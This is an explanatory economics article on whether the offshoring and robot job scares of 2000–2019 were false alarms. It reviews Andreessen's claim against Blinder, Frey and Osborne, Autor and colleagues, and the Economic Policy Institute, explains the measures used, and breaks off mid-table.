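# The Outsourcing and Robot Job Scares: What Happened to Jobs and Wages, 2000–2019

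## Two job scares and the measures needed to judge them

Between 2000 and 2019, Americans went through two job scares. In the 2000s, many feared that the internet would let employers send office jobs to India and other low-wage countries. Economists call this offshoring. Most people at the time called it "outsourcing", though that word strictly covers any work a company buys from an outside supplier, at home or abroad. In the 2010s, the fear shifted to robots and software.

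Some technology investors now treat both episodes as evidence about AI. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (March 2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, described the outsourcing and robot scares as moral panics and wrote that the economy came out of them in 2019 "with the most jobs at the highest wages ever". That June, he made the same point about the whole world on the firm's website. Fortune (2026) still placed a16z in the "excited" camp of the argument over AI and jobs.

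National employment can rise even while trade or machines put many people out of work. The claim could therefore be right about 2019 and still leave open whether the warnings were well founded and how large the losses were. Answering those questions requires knowing what was destroying jobs, when, and which statistics would show the losses.

### Three forces

American companies had moved factory work abroad for decades before call centres became a worry. The Congressional Research Service's *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers*, a 2012 briefing for members of Congress, traces the practice to the 1970s and 1980s, when big manufacturers opened overseas plants in response to Japanese and European competition. Around 2000, cheap, fast voice and data links let firms do the same with services such as writing software, processing credit-card receipts and reading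 hospital scans. The Y2K problem, a flaw in how older programs stored dates, also encouraged offshoring. Programmers were scarce in the late 1990s, so American firms hired companies, mainly in India, to repair the code, and reportedly liked the results. The 2001 recession then led employers to look for savings.

Nobody has a full count of the jobs lost to offshoring. From 2004 the government asked employers whether they had moved work abroad, but only when a firm with at least 50 employees laid off at least 50 people for more than a month. The figures also leave out jobs that companies created abroad instead of at home.

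Competition from Chinese factory goods is separate from outsourcing. An American furniture maker can lose its customers to a Chinese rival without any American company moving work abroad, and the internet has little to do with it. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) puts US imports from China at $26 billion in 1991 and $330 billion in 2007, both in 2007 dollars, with a sharp acceleration from 2001. The same economists' follow-up, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), dates the levelling-off to 2010. Outsourcing and Chinese competition overlap somewhat, since China had also let multinational companies set up there.

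Robots and software replace workers without moving the work elsewhere. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) uses the industry's definition of an industrial robot: a machine that runs without an operator and can be reprogrammed for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. A crane doesn't count because it needs an operator, and a textile loom doesn't count because it does only one thing. The definition also excludes software, so evidence about robots is not evidence about automation in general. By this definition, the number of robots in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007. The increase in the United States was about one robot per thousand workers, and carmakers used more robots than any other industry.

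Acemoglu and Restrepo found no strong link across industries between robot adoption and Chinese imports, offshoring or investment in information technology. This makes the effects of robots easier to separate from those of the other three.

The popular labels fit the dates badly. While the public argued about programmers and call centres, China was exporting large quantities of shoes, toys, luggage and furniture. The robot stock had already quadrupled by 2007, before the decade that Andreessen assigns to the robot panic. A verdict on "the outsourcing panic" therefore depends a good deal on whether the term covers only the office jobs people were talking about or also the factory jobs that Chinese competition threatened in the same years.

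### The economy from 2000 to early 2020

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the standard dates for American recessions. Its committee picks the months when economic activity peaks and bottoms out. The table lists these dates beside those of China's trade. China first applied to join the world trading system in 1986 and got in after 15 years of talks, according to the USTR's *Background Information on China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*, a summary by the US government's trade negotiators.

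| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | The share of American adults in work peaks |
| March 2001 | A 120-month expansion ends and a recession begins |
| November 2001 | The recession ends after 8 months |
| December 2001 | China joins the World Trade Organization, the body that oversees the rules of international trade |
| December 2007 | A 73-month expansion ends and the Great Recession begins |
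| June 2009 | The Great Recession ends after 18 months |
| 2010 | The surge in Chinese imports levels off |
| February 2020 | A 128-month expansion, the longest since the NBER's record begins in 1854, ends with the pandemic |

A recession ends when the economy reaches its low point, and the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* notes that the climb back to the earlier peak can take far longer than the recession itself. Because 2019 came at the top of a very long recovery, when almost any measure of the labour market looks good, comparing it with 2010 would mostly measure the recovery. It is fairer to compare 2019 with earlier high points, above all 2000 but also 2007.

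### Jobs and employment rates

The employment level is the number of people in work. The government's monthly household survey counts anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week, and it counts a person with two jobs once, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* explains. The government's counts from employers' payrolls measure jobs, so that person appears twice. Both totals tend to grow with the population, so a country that adds people every year will set employment records in most years when it is not in or just out of a recession.

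The employment rate, also called the employment-to-population ratio, divides the number of people in work by the number of adults. The official American version takes everyone aged 16 and over outside the armed forces, prisons and nursing homes. An invented country shows how far the two measures can part:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (millions) | 100 | 120 |
| People in work (millions) | 64 | 72 |
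| Employment rate | 64% | 60% |
| Unemployed (millions) | 3 | 3 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |

This country has a record number of people in work, 8 million more than before, yet an adult picked at random is less likely to have a job. Keeping the old employment rate would have required 76.8 million people in work, 4.8 million more than it has. Something similar happened in the United States between February 2000 and February 2015, when employment grew by 11.7 million while the employment rate fell by more than five percentage points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of the Employment-Population Ratio* (2015).

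Unemployment in the invented country improved, which looks odd beside a falling employment rate. The reason is that the unemployment rate leaves most people without work out of the calculation. It divides the unemployed by the labour force, meaning people who either have a job or are looking for one, and apart from workers on temporary layoff a person has to have actively looked within the past four weeks to count as unemployed. Someone who gives up looking leaves the labour force and disappears from the rate. The measures connect through an identity:

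$$\text{employment rate} = \text{participation rate} \times (1 - \text{unemployment rate})$$

The participation rate is the share of adults in the labour force. In the invented country it fell from 67% to 62.5%, enough to lower the employment rate even though unemployment also fell. If workers who lose factory jobs stop searching, the unemployment rate will eventually look healthy even though the employment rate remains low.

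The employment rate also has a weakness, because it can fall when more people retire. Abraham and Kearney (2018), in *Explaining the Decline in the U.S. Employment-to-Population Ratio*, separate two reasons for a fall: the population may be aging, or people of a given age may be less likely to work than before. Either could have lowered the invented country's rate from 64% to 60%. Suppose that at the start it had 60 million people aged 25 to 54, of whom 80% worked, and 40 million younger and older adults, of whom 40% worked. If the 20 million extra adults were all of retirement age and 40% of them worked, the overall rate would fall to exactly 60% even though nobody's job prospects had worsened. If instead the age mix stayed the same and 40% of the younger and older adults still worked, the rate among those aged 25 to 54 must have dropped from 80% to about 73%, which would be a serious problem.

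The prime-age employment rate, for people aged 25 to 54, distinguishes the two cases because few people in that range are retired or still in school. It is probably the best single number for the question here, but it doesn't measure pay, and it counts a part-time job the same as a full-time one.

### Wages

The claim "highest wages ever" needs the same unpacking. A real wage is pay adjusted for the rise in consumer prices, so it depends on which price index the economist uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2019* (2020) gives average inflation over those four decades as 3.2% a year on the most common consumer price index and 2.7% on the index for personal consumption spending. Compounded over 40 years, that difference makes the same final wage about a fifth higher, relative to the starting wage, on the second index than on the first.

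It also matters whether a wage figure is an average or a median. The average is total pay divided by the number of workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *What is the state of U.S. wages?* defines the median as the wage that half the workforce earns more than and half earns less than. If five workers earn $10, $15, $20, $25 and $30 an hour, the average and the median are both $20. If the best-paid worker's wage rises to $80, the average rises to $30 but the median stays at $20. Andreessen does not specify which he means, and the average can reach a record even if the typical worker got no raise.

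Job losses can raise measured wages. If the $10 worker in the original five loses their job and stops looking, the average and median of the remaining four are both $22.50, although nobody has had a raise. The Congressional Research Service notes this problem in its own wage series, because low-paid workers who drop out disappear from the data, but it could not estimate the size of the effect. Good wage figures therefore need to be read together with any fall in the employment rate.

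### Fewer jobs than there would have been

"Jobs fell" compares employment on two dates, while "jobs were fewer than they would have been" compares actual employment with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the trade or technology in question. Suppose imports reduced employment in the invented country by 2 million. Employment still rose by 8 million to a record 72 million, but it would have reached 74 million without the imports.

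Nobody can observe the 74 million, so economists compare places that the force hit hard with places it mostly missed. In the United States, they usually compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most residents both live and work. Researchers defined 741 of these zones from commuting records in the 1990 census, and Autor and colleagues use the 722 that cover the mainland.

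They then give each zone a number for its exposure to Chinese imports, based on its industries at the start of the period:

$$\text{exposure of a zone} = \sum_{\text{industries}} \frac{\text{zone's workers in the industry}}{\text{national workers in the industry}} \times \frac{\text{growth in Chinese imports}}{\text{all workers in the zone}}$$

If furniture imports grow by $10 billion and a zone with 100,000 workers has 2% of the country's furniture workers, the formula assigns it $200 million of the new imports, or $2,000 per worker. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that disputes how much harm China did, describes the method the same way, saying that a zone with 4% of the industry's workers counts as hit twice as hard as one with 2%. The formula measures where the competing producers are. The imported furniture is sold everywhere, and no one tracks where it goes. Most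 of the variation in exposure comes from which goods a place makes. The overall size of its manufacturing sector explains less than a quarter, so a town that sews clothes can be far more exposed than an equally industrial town that makes other goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure robot exposure in much the same way, using the spread of robots in 19 industries and each zone's earlier mix of those industries.

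Directly comparing exposed and unexposed zones can still mislead. If Americans want more mobile phones, imports of Chinese electronics rise and American electronics firms may hire as well, which makes the harm from competition look smaller than it is. Economists address this with an instrumental variable, which is correlated with the cause under study but not with the other factors that distort the comparison. Autor and colleagues use the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, among them Germany, Japan and Australia. Higher American demand does not explain why these countries also bought more from China in the same years, so growth common to all these markets more likely comes from changes in China, such as more productive factories and lower trade barriers. They use the foreign sales to predict each zone's exposure, then measure how local jobs changed with the predicted part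 alone. For robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo use adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States as the instrument.

This approach fails if some other shock hit the same industries across the rich world at the same time. For instance, new machinery might have weakened labour-intensive factories everywhere and made it easier for Chinese goods to enter these markets. Autor and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, but they reply that China's export growth tracks changes specific to China, including very fast productivity growth and major policy reform.

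Even a sound comparison between zones gives only a relative effect. Suppose the employment rate in an exposed zone falls by 3 points relative to an unexposed zone of the same size. The exposed zone may have lost 3 points and the other none, for an average loss of 1.5. Or the exposed zone may have lost 1 point while the other gained 2 because cheaper goods left people there with more to spend, for an average gain of 0.5. Or the exposed zone may have lost 4 points and the other 1, for an average loss of 2.5. The local comparison is the same in all three cases. To get a national figure for robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo have to add a model of how commuting zones trade with one another, so the accuracy of their national estimate depends on that model.

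## What the warnings of the 2000s and 2010s said

Most of the numbers quoted during the two scares were counts of jobs that employers could, in principle, send abroad or automate, not estimates of how many fewer jobs the country would have. The first famous number, a forecast of how many jobs would actually move abroad, was an exception.

### Forrester's 3.3 million

In late 2002 Forrester, an American company that sells research on technology to businesses, predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. Datamation, a trade publication, reported that this would shift $136 billion in wages to countries such as India, Russia, China and the Philippines. In May 2004 Forrester raised its forecast to 3.4 million jobs and predicted that 830,000 would move by the end of 2005, up from its earlier estimate of 588,000.

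Forrester's analysts surveyed companies, made four trips to India to meet suppliers, and rated each type of job on factors such as how far employers had already automated the work and whether workers abroad had the skills to do it. They then guessed how fast companies would act and gave a date, which made their forecast much easier to prove wrong than the estimates that followed. By Forrester's count, 315,000 jobs had moved abroad by the end of 2003, less than 1% of the jobs in the affected categories.

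### Blinder's list of occupations

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought these losses were the start of a much larger shift. In a 2006 essay in *Foreign Affairs* he separated services that need personal contact from those that workers can deliver electronically with little loss of quality. The division had little to do with education, since he considered taxi drivers and brain surgeons safe but typists and financial analysts exposed. Sorting the economy roughly by industry, he guessed that 42 to 56 million American jobs could be offshored, 14 million of them in manufacturing.

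Blinder's guess was far above other estimates. In 2005 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated that 11% of private-sector service jobs worldwide could go to developing countries within about five years. On a similar basis, Blinder's guess came to between 31% and 47% of American private-sector service jobs. He thought some of the gap came from McKinsey's short horizon and its inclusion of countries whose languages few people in India could work in. But he conceded that the gap was too wide for such details to explain, and he made a new estimate, this time by occupation.

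For *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), Blinder and a research assistant read through a database of occupational tasks and activities built for the US Labor Department. They asked up to three questions about each of 817 occupations. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States? If not, does the worker have to be physically close to the rest of the work unit? If so, does the whole unit have to be in the United States?

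| Category | Answers | Occupations | Workers in 2004 (millions) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable (score 76–100) | Worker can be anywhere | 59 | 8.2 | Programmers, data entry |
| Offshorable (51–75) | Worker must be with the unit, but the unit can move abroad | 151 | 20.7 | Most factory jobs, credit analysts |
| Non-offshorable (26–50) | Worker must be with the unit, and the unit must stay | 74 | 8.8 | Shipping clerks, radio announcers |
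| Highly non-offshorable (0–25) | Worker must be at a particular US place | 533 | 92.6 | Child care, doctors, taxi drivers |

Within the first three categories, the exact score depended largely on how much the job requires face-to-face contact with customers, because quality falls when a phone or screen replaces it. Some judgments were subjective. A university can broadcast a lecture from anywhere, but Blinder assumed that students would lose too much and counted college teaching as safe.

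The number of offshorable jobs depends on which categories are included. The top two categories held 22.2% of 2004 jobs, or 28.9 million. Adding the upper part of the third category raises the share to 25.6%, and adding the whole category raises it to 29.0%, or 37.8 million. Blinder's best guess was 26% to 29%. He warned that the scores only rank occupations, so a score of 95 does not mean a 95% chance of moving offshore.

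Blinder also tested his ranking and found that it depended quite a lot on his own judgment. A mechanical index built from five of the database's ratings had a rank correlation with his list of only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical order. Some of the index's results were implausible, such as rating telemarketers among the hardest jobs to move. A human resources professional who scored the occupations independently agreed with him on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases. For the jobs that both thought could move, their rankings had a correlation of 0.38. Blinder's division between jobs that could move and jobs that could not therefore holds up fairly well, but his ranking of the jobs that could move is unreliable.

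Blinder said he was not forecasting how many of these jobs would leave, since the United States still had steel and textile workers after decades of foreign competition. Three months later, in *Offshoring* (Blinder 2007), he came closer to a forecast, saying he expected a painful transition over decades in which tens of millions of Americans would lose jobs to offshoring. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that only a fraction of the 30 to 40 million exposed jobs would move, because even 20 million would be at least half of them.

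These were gross losses. Blinder thought the most reasonable estimate of the net loss, once the economy had adjusted, was zero, and he wrote that people on his side of the debate did not expect mass unemployment. He worried that during the adjustment millions of people would have to change occupation, unemployment would be higher for several years, and real wages would fall for service workers who had never faced foreign competition before. When Andreessen points to the record number of jobs in 2019, he is describing an outcome that Blinder had predicted.

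### How Frey and Osborne got 47%

In the 2010s the worry moved to machines. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two researchers at MIT, argued in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that computers were taking on work, such as driving, that had seemed to need a human. Their main concern was that workers with ordinary skills would not share in the gains. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, went further in *Rise of the Robots: Technology and the Threat of a Jobless Future* (2015). He doubted that new jobs would replace the old ones this time and proposed a guaranteed income.

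The number that everyone remembers came from two Oxford academics, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, built on Blinder's approach and used a later version of the same database. They worked in four steps:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.
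2. They picked nine ratings from the database for abilities that machines lacked. Three concerned dexterity and cramped workplaces, two creativity, and four social skills such as negotiation.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the label from the nine ratings. It gives each occupation a score $f$ and converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-f})$. They then applied it to all 702 occupations.
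4. They added up all the workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7. This came to 47% of US employment. Another 19% fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% below.

To check the classifier, they repeatedly trained it on half of the 70 labels and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the two correctly about 89% of the time. This shows only that the hand labels followed a consistent pattern. Nobody could compare the labels with actual automation, because most of the technology was not yet in wide use.

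The last step is also crude, because it counts every worker in an occupation at 0.71 and none in an occupation at 0.69. The 47% would therefore not be the expected share of jobs lost even if the probabilities were right.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and did not count jobs that the technology might create. Their only time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

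### Why a different method gave 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's main objection to Frey and Osborne's estimates, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), is that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. They gave shop assistants a 92% chance, but only 4% work without either.

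Arntz and colleagues therefore studied individual workers, using an international survey in which people reported their own tasks. They matched each American in the survey with the Frey and Osborne probabilities for that person's occupation. Because the survey recorded only broad occupations, each worker began with several possible probabilities, and a repeated calculation gave more weight to those that best fitted the worker's tasks and background. They then used the statistical relationship between tasks and probabilities to predict one probability for each worker. Only 9% of American workers had a predicted probability of 70% or higher. The average share across 21 rich countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

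The 9% estimate has weaknesses too. It starts from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so it is not an independent measure of what machines can do. Predictions from a regression also cluster closer to the middle than the values it was fitted to, which may explain part of the drop from 47%. Many workers' estimated risk fell from well above the 70% line to somewhere below it, which does not mean their jobs were safe. Still, the comparison shows that the 47% estimate depends heavily on treating everyone in an occupation as identical.

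Arntz and colleagues did not treat even their 9% estimate as a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new machines create demand for labour elsewhere.

### From "could" to "will"

Forrester's figure frightened people even with little distortion. Three months after it appeared, Vaas (2003), in *Offshore Outsourcing*, told technology workers that it was "high time to be frightened" of losing their jobs. Time magazine called the number a mantra of the jobless recovery, and according to HeraldNet's *Flight of jobs abroad on rise*, members of Congress and labour activists treated it as cause for great alarm.

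The political controversy over outsourcing peaked in 2004. Gregory Mankiw, then chairman of President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, told reporters that outsourcing was a new kind of trade and probably good for the economy in the long run, though some workers would suffer and need help. The *Los Angeles Times* ran the story under the headline "Bush Supports Shift of Jobs Overseas". Within two days the Republican Speaker of the House had attacked Mankiw, and John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, was denouncing "Benedict Arnold" executives, after the American general who defected to the British. In *The Politics and Economics of Offshore Outsourcing*, Mankiw and Swagel (2005) counted more than 1,000 references to outsourcing in four big newspapers in 2004, against fewer than 300 in each of the two years before. Swagel had been Mankiw's chief of staff, so both had a stake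 in the controversy, but anyone can check the newspaper count.

The public sided with the critics. Daily Research News Online's *Strong Opposition to Outsourcing* (2004) covers a Harris Poll from that March in which only 16% of Americans agreed that outsourcing was good for the economy. By 69% to 17%, respondents favoured a special tax on companies that replaced Americans with cheaper foreign workers. These answers show dislike of the practice, but not how many people feared for their own jobs.

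The shift from "could" to "will" was plainer with the 47% estimate, as headlines announced that robots and AI would take nearly half of all jobs. Other researchers applied the American probabilities to their own countries and got 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany. Williams (2020) reports in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, a profile of the economist, that Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England adopted the method, as did popular writers such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned of unprecedented unemployment.

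Frey and Osborne are partly to blame because, alongside their careful disclaimers, they wrote that computers were likely to replace most workers in transport and logistics and most office support staff. They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Workers seem to have been calmer, at least in Germany, where 13% of employees in a 2016 survey thought a machine was likely to take their job. That is close to the 12% that Arntz and colleagues calculated for the country.

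### Who predicted mass unemployment

Forrester, Blinder and McKinsey did not predict mass unemployment. Forrester's forecast of 3.4 million jobs moving offshore came to about 2.4% of a workforce of 140 million. Spread over 13 years, that is about 260,000 jobs a year, in a country where, by Blinder's figure, more than four million workers lose or gain a job every month. Blinder explicitly rejected the idea of mass unemployment, and McKinsey's 11% was only the share of jobs that companies could move.

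Arntz and colleagues read Frey and Osborne as arguing that machines would probably destroy jobs faster than the economy created them, which could lead to unprecedented unemployment. But Frey and Osborne conclude that low-skilled workers will move into tasks that need creative and social skills, if they can acquire those skills. They predict upheaval but leave open how many jobs there will be in the long run.

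Ford and Harari come closest to predicting a future without enough work. The "panic" Andreessen describes was real, but its most extreme version came from popular books and headlines. The researchers whose numbers contributed to the panic mostly made narrower claims, which a record number of jobs does not refute.

### The dates

The outsourcing scare followed the recession that began in early 2001. Mankiw and Swagel put the job losses at nearly 750,000 in the first six months of the recession and another 1.3 million in the six months after the September 11 attacks. Forrester's figure for offshored service jobs was much smaller, at 315,000. Newspapers mentioned outsourcing about 20 times a month in 2002 and early 2003, and about 50 times a month by the end of 2003, when hiring was still weak. Interest fell after the 2004 election.

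Chinese imports kept surging for several years after newspapers lost interest. In 2007 Blinder guessed that offshoring had eliminated fewer than a million American service jobs, and noted that factory job losses had begun years earlier and were much larger.

The robot scare was late in a different way, since the number of industrial robots had already quadrupled four years before Brynjolfsson and McAfee's first book. Sales kept climbing, and Frey and Osborne cite a record 166,000 robots sold worldwide in 2011. But their warning was mainly about newer technology that few employers had adopted, such as driverless vehicles and software that recognises patterns. Evidence that welding robots eliminated jobs in the 1990s is therefore little help in judging whether their 47% estimate was right.

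2019 was also too early to judge all of the warnings. Forrester's forecast ran to 2015 and McKinsey's ended around 2010, so both could be judged by then. But Blinder described what might become possible by some point between 2017 and 2027, and Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs from 2023 to 2033, so it had not begun. They did expect the highest-risk occupations to be automated relatively soon, so if their ranking was accurate, those occupations should have started to shrink by 2019, whatever happened to total employment.

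## Three views of what the scares amounted to

Almost nobody disputes that foreign suppliers and machines replaced some American workers after 2000, but people disagree about what happened to those workers and whether machines caused a weak labour market.

### False alarm

Andreessen's line about 2019 opens an essay that is mostly about something else. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* he mentions the two panics, puts off the usual economic arguments, and claims that regulation keeps new technology out of most of the economy, so AI could not raise overall unemployment even if the pessimists were right. The economic case came three months later, when Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, set out why technology creates as much work as it removes. His colleague at a16z, George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, added historical examples. Put together,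 their argument runs:

1. Prominent people warned that outsourcing, and then automation, would soon cause mass unemployment.
2. There is no fixed amount of work. When technology makes something cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and supplying those things takes workers.
3. The people who lost the old jobs get new ones, and competition between employers raises pay as workers become more productive. *(Most open to challenge.)*
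4. By late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.
5. The warnings were therefore false alarms.

Both men accuse the pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work done by machines leaves less for people. The accusation fits the popular books better than it fits researchers such as Blinder, who expected no net loss of jobs in the long run.

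A small example shows why the belief is wrong. Suppose 100 workers each earn $1,000 a week and together make 1,000 chairs a week. If wages are the only cost and the maker takes no profit, a chair costs $100. A new tool then doubles each worker's output, and competition pushes the price down to $50. If buyers still want only 1,000 chairs, the factory needs 50 workers. But buyers now spend $50,000 a week on chairs instead of $100,000. They spend the $50,000 they save on, say, restaurant meals, which pays for 50 new jobs at the same wage. Total employment is still 100, and people have the same chairs plus the meals.

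How many of the jobs stay in the chair industry depends on the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If output per worker rises by a factor $A$ and the price falls in proportion, sales grow by a factor $A^{\varepsilon}$ while each chair needs only $1/A$ as much labour. Employment in the industry therefore changes by a factor of

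$$A^{\varepsilon} \times \frac{1}{A} = A^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

With $A = 2$, the example gives:

| Elasticity | Chairs sold | Chair workers | Change in jobs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | +50 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | +29 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | −41 |

The total is 100 in every row only because the example assumes that buyers spend all the money they save and that laid-off chair makers can work as cooks.

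The argument is weakest where demand barely responds to price. George concedes in a footnote that a household has little use for a third car, however cheap. Such an industry cannot rehire the workers it displaces, so the argument depends on other industries hiring them. Farming, the classic case, employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2% in 2017 by George's figures, although output nearly tripled. Andreessen overstates the case when he writes that technology generally increases the number of jobs in the industry that adopts it. That is true only when the elasticity of demand is above 1, though his conclusion about the whole economy doesn't depend on this claim.

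George's more recent examples are less convincing than his farming example. He counts about 1 million lost bookkeeping jobs against 1.5 million new jobs for financial analysts. He also notes that travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, while their average weekly pay rose from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. These figures don't track individual workers. George uses the national employment rate to infer that former travel agents found other work. If agencies laid off their lowest-paid staff first, average pay would have risen even if nobody got a raise.

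The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more automation, reaches the same verdict as Andreessen. Nine years after Frey and Osborne's paper, ITIF's *Oops* cited 16 million jobs added since 2013 and a correlation of only 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its later job losses. The 16 million is a poor test because 2013 was still early in the recovery from the Great Recession. ITIF also treats the 47% as a forecast of jobs destroyed, which Frey and Osborne said it was not. Its explanation still deserves attention, because ITIF thinks the technology disappointed and left little change to absorb, whereas Andreessen thinks the economy absorbed a great deal.

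Andreessen has kept making his case. In October 2025 he added that even if machines did take the jobs, prices would collapse and people would have enormous spending power (Fortune, 2025). Lower prices would help only people who still had an income. His firm has a financial interest in the debate because it has invested billions in AI companies.

### Concentrated harm

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who study Chinese imports, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who study robots, begin with the workers and places that lose the old jobs. Their research supports this argument:

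1. Imports and robots hit particular industries, and those industries cluster in particular places.
2. Many of the jobs that make up for the losses appear in other places and need other skills.
3. Displaced workers are slow to move or retrain, so imports and robots reduce employment and income in exposed places for many years. *(Most open to challenge.)*
4. Gains that spread thinly over the rest of the country can hide those losses in the national total.
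5. A record number of jobs is therefore compatible with serious and lasting harm.

Suppose that all 100 makers in the chair example live in one town, whose residents do 2% of the country's spending. When the price of chairs halves, 50 of the makers lose their jobs. Buyers across the country spend the money they save near where they live, which creates 50 new jobs, but only about one of them is in the chair town. The town ends up with about 49 fewer jobs, while the country's total is unchanged.

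Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the damage from the surge in Chinese imports was still visible almost a decade after the surge levelled off. Economists used to expect workers who lost their jobs to find other work fairly quickly, which would have made the harm brief.

Acemoglu and Restrepo explain how machines affect jobs by treating production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Making a chair takes sawing, sanding and assembly. When a machine takes over the sanding, the factory needs fewer people for each chair. This is the displacement effect. The chair also becomes cheaper, so the factory sells more of them and buyers have money left for other things. This is the productivity effect, and Andreessen describes the same chain.

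The productivity effect may not be larger than the displacement effect. If a machine cuts the cost of a chair from $100 to $50, buyers have $50 a chair to spend on something else. If it cuts the cost only to $98, they have $2, yet it may displace just as many people. Machines that are only slightly better than workers are therefore a greater threat to them than machines that are much better.

New tasks also create work, which economists call the reinstatement effect. The sanding machine needs someone to program and repair it, and *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of the research, gives similar examples from office computers, such as software maintenance and data management. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and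 slower productivity growth. It infers the first two from industry data, chiefly labour's share of each industry's income. A loss of bargaining power also lowers that share, so some of what the paper counts as displacement may be due to weaker unions.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and others that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. George uses much the same fact to argue that new jobs always arrive. But new titles may now be appearing more slowly. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of labour in 2000, while titles added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for 9.9% in 2018, though that period was almost twice as long. Those two percentages are shaky, since the economist Jeffrey Lin used a different starting list and put new work at only 4.4% in 2000.

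The evidence on who gets the new work supports Andreessen's view less well. Among professionals, 74% work in job titles introduced after 1940, and Lin found that new work is concentrated in dense places with many skilled workers. A laid-off furniture worker in a small town would have a hard time getting it.

The claim about cause and duration is still the weak point, because an unrelated shock to the same industries could explain part of the gap between places. Acemoglu and Restrepo also conclude that robots reduced employment nationwide, which is more than this argument requires.

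### Weak demand and weak bargaining power

If buyers put the $50,000 they saved on chairs in the bank instead of spending it on meals, the 50 laid-off workers may stay unemployed. The tool cost them their old jobs, but too little spending keeps them out of new ones. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, which campaigns for higher wages and stronger unions, think this describes the years after 2000 better than any story about robots. Mishel and Bivens (2017), in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, argue roughly as follows:

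1. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would have grown fast, and so would investment in equipment and software. *(Most open to challenge.)*
2. Both slowed sharply in the 2000s and stayed slow.
3. Automation therefore did not cause the weak growth of jobs and ordinary wages.
4. Governments did, by tolerating high unemployment, managing globalisation badly and letting unions and labour standards weaken.
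5. Better policy could have prevented most of the damage.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of labour productivity, which is output divided by hours worked. If machines had replaced 47% of workers over 20 years while output stayed the same, output per hour would have risen by 89%, or about 3.2% a year, before counting any other improvement. If the displaced workers had found equally productive jobs, total output would have risen instead, and productivity would have grown by the same amount.

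Productivity growth slowed after 2005. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity outside farming grew 3.3% a year from 1998 to 2005 but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2018, compared with an average of 2.1% since 1947. Between 2010 and 2018, at the height of the robot scare, it grew 0.8% a year. Growth rose to 1.9% in 2019, still below the long-run average. *The Looming Threat of Automation* (2016), from the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research, had also cited weak productivity growth as evidence against the robot scare.

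Investment slowed too. The Economic Policy Institute calculated these average annual growth rates, in per cent, from data that an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compiled:

| Period | Labour productivity | Capital | IT equipment | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1995 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 12.9 | 16.4 |
| 1995–2002 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 15.6 | 16.3 |
| 2002–2007 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
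| 2007–2016 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

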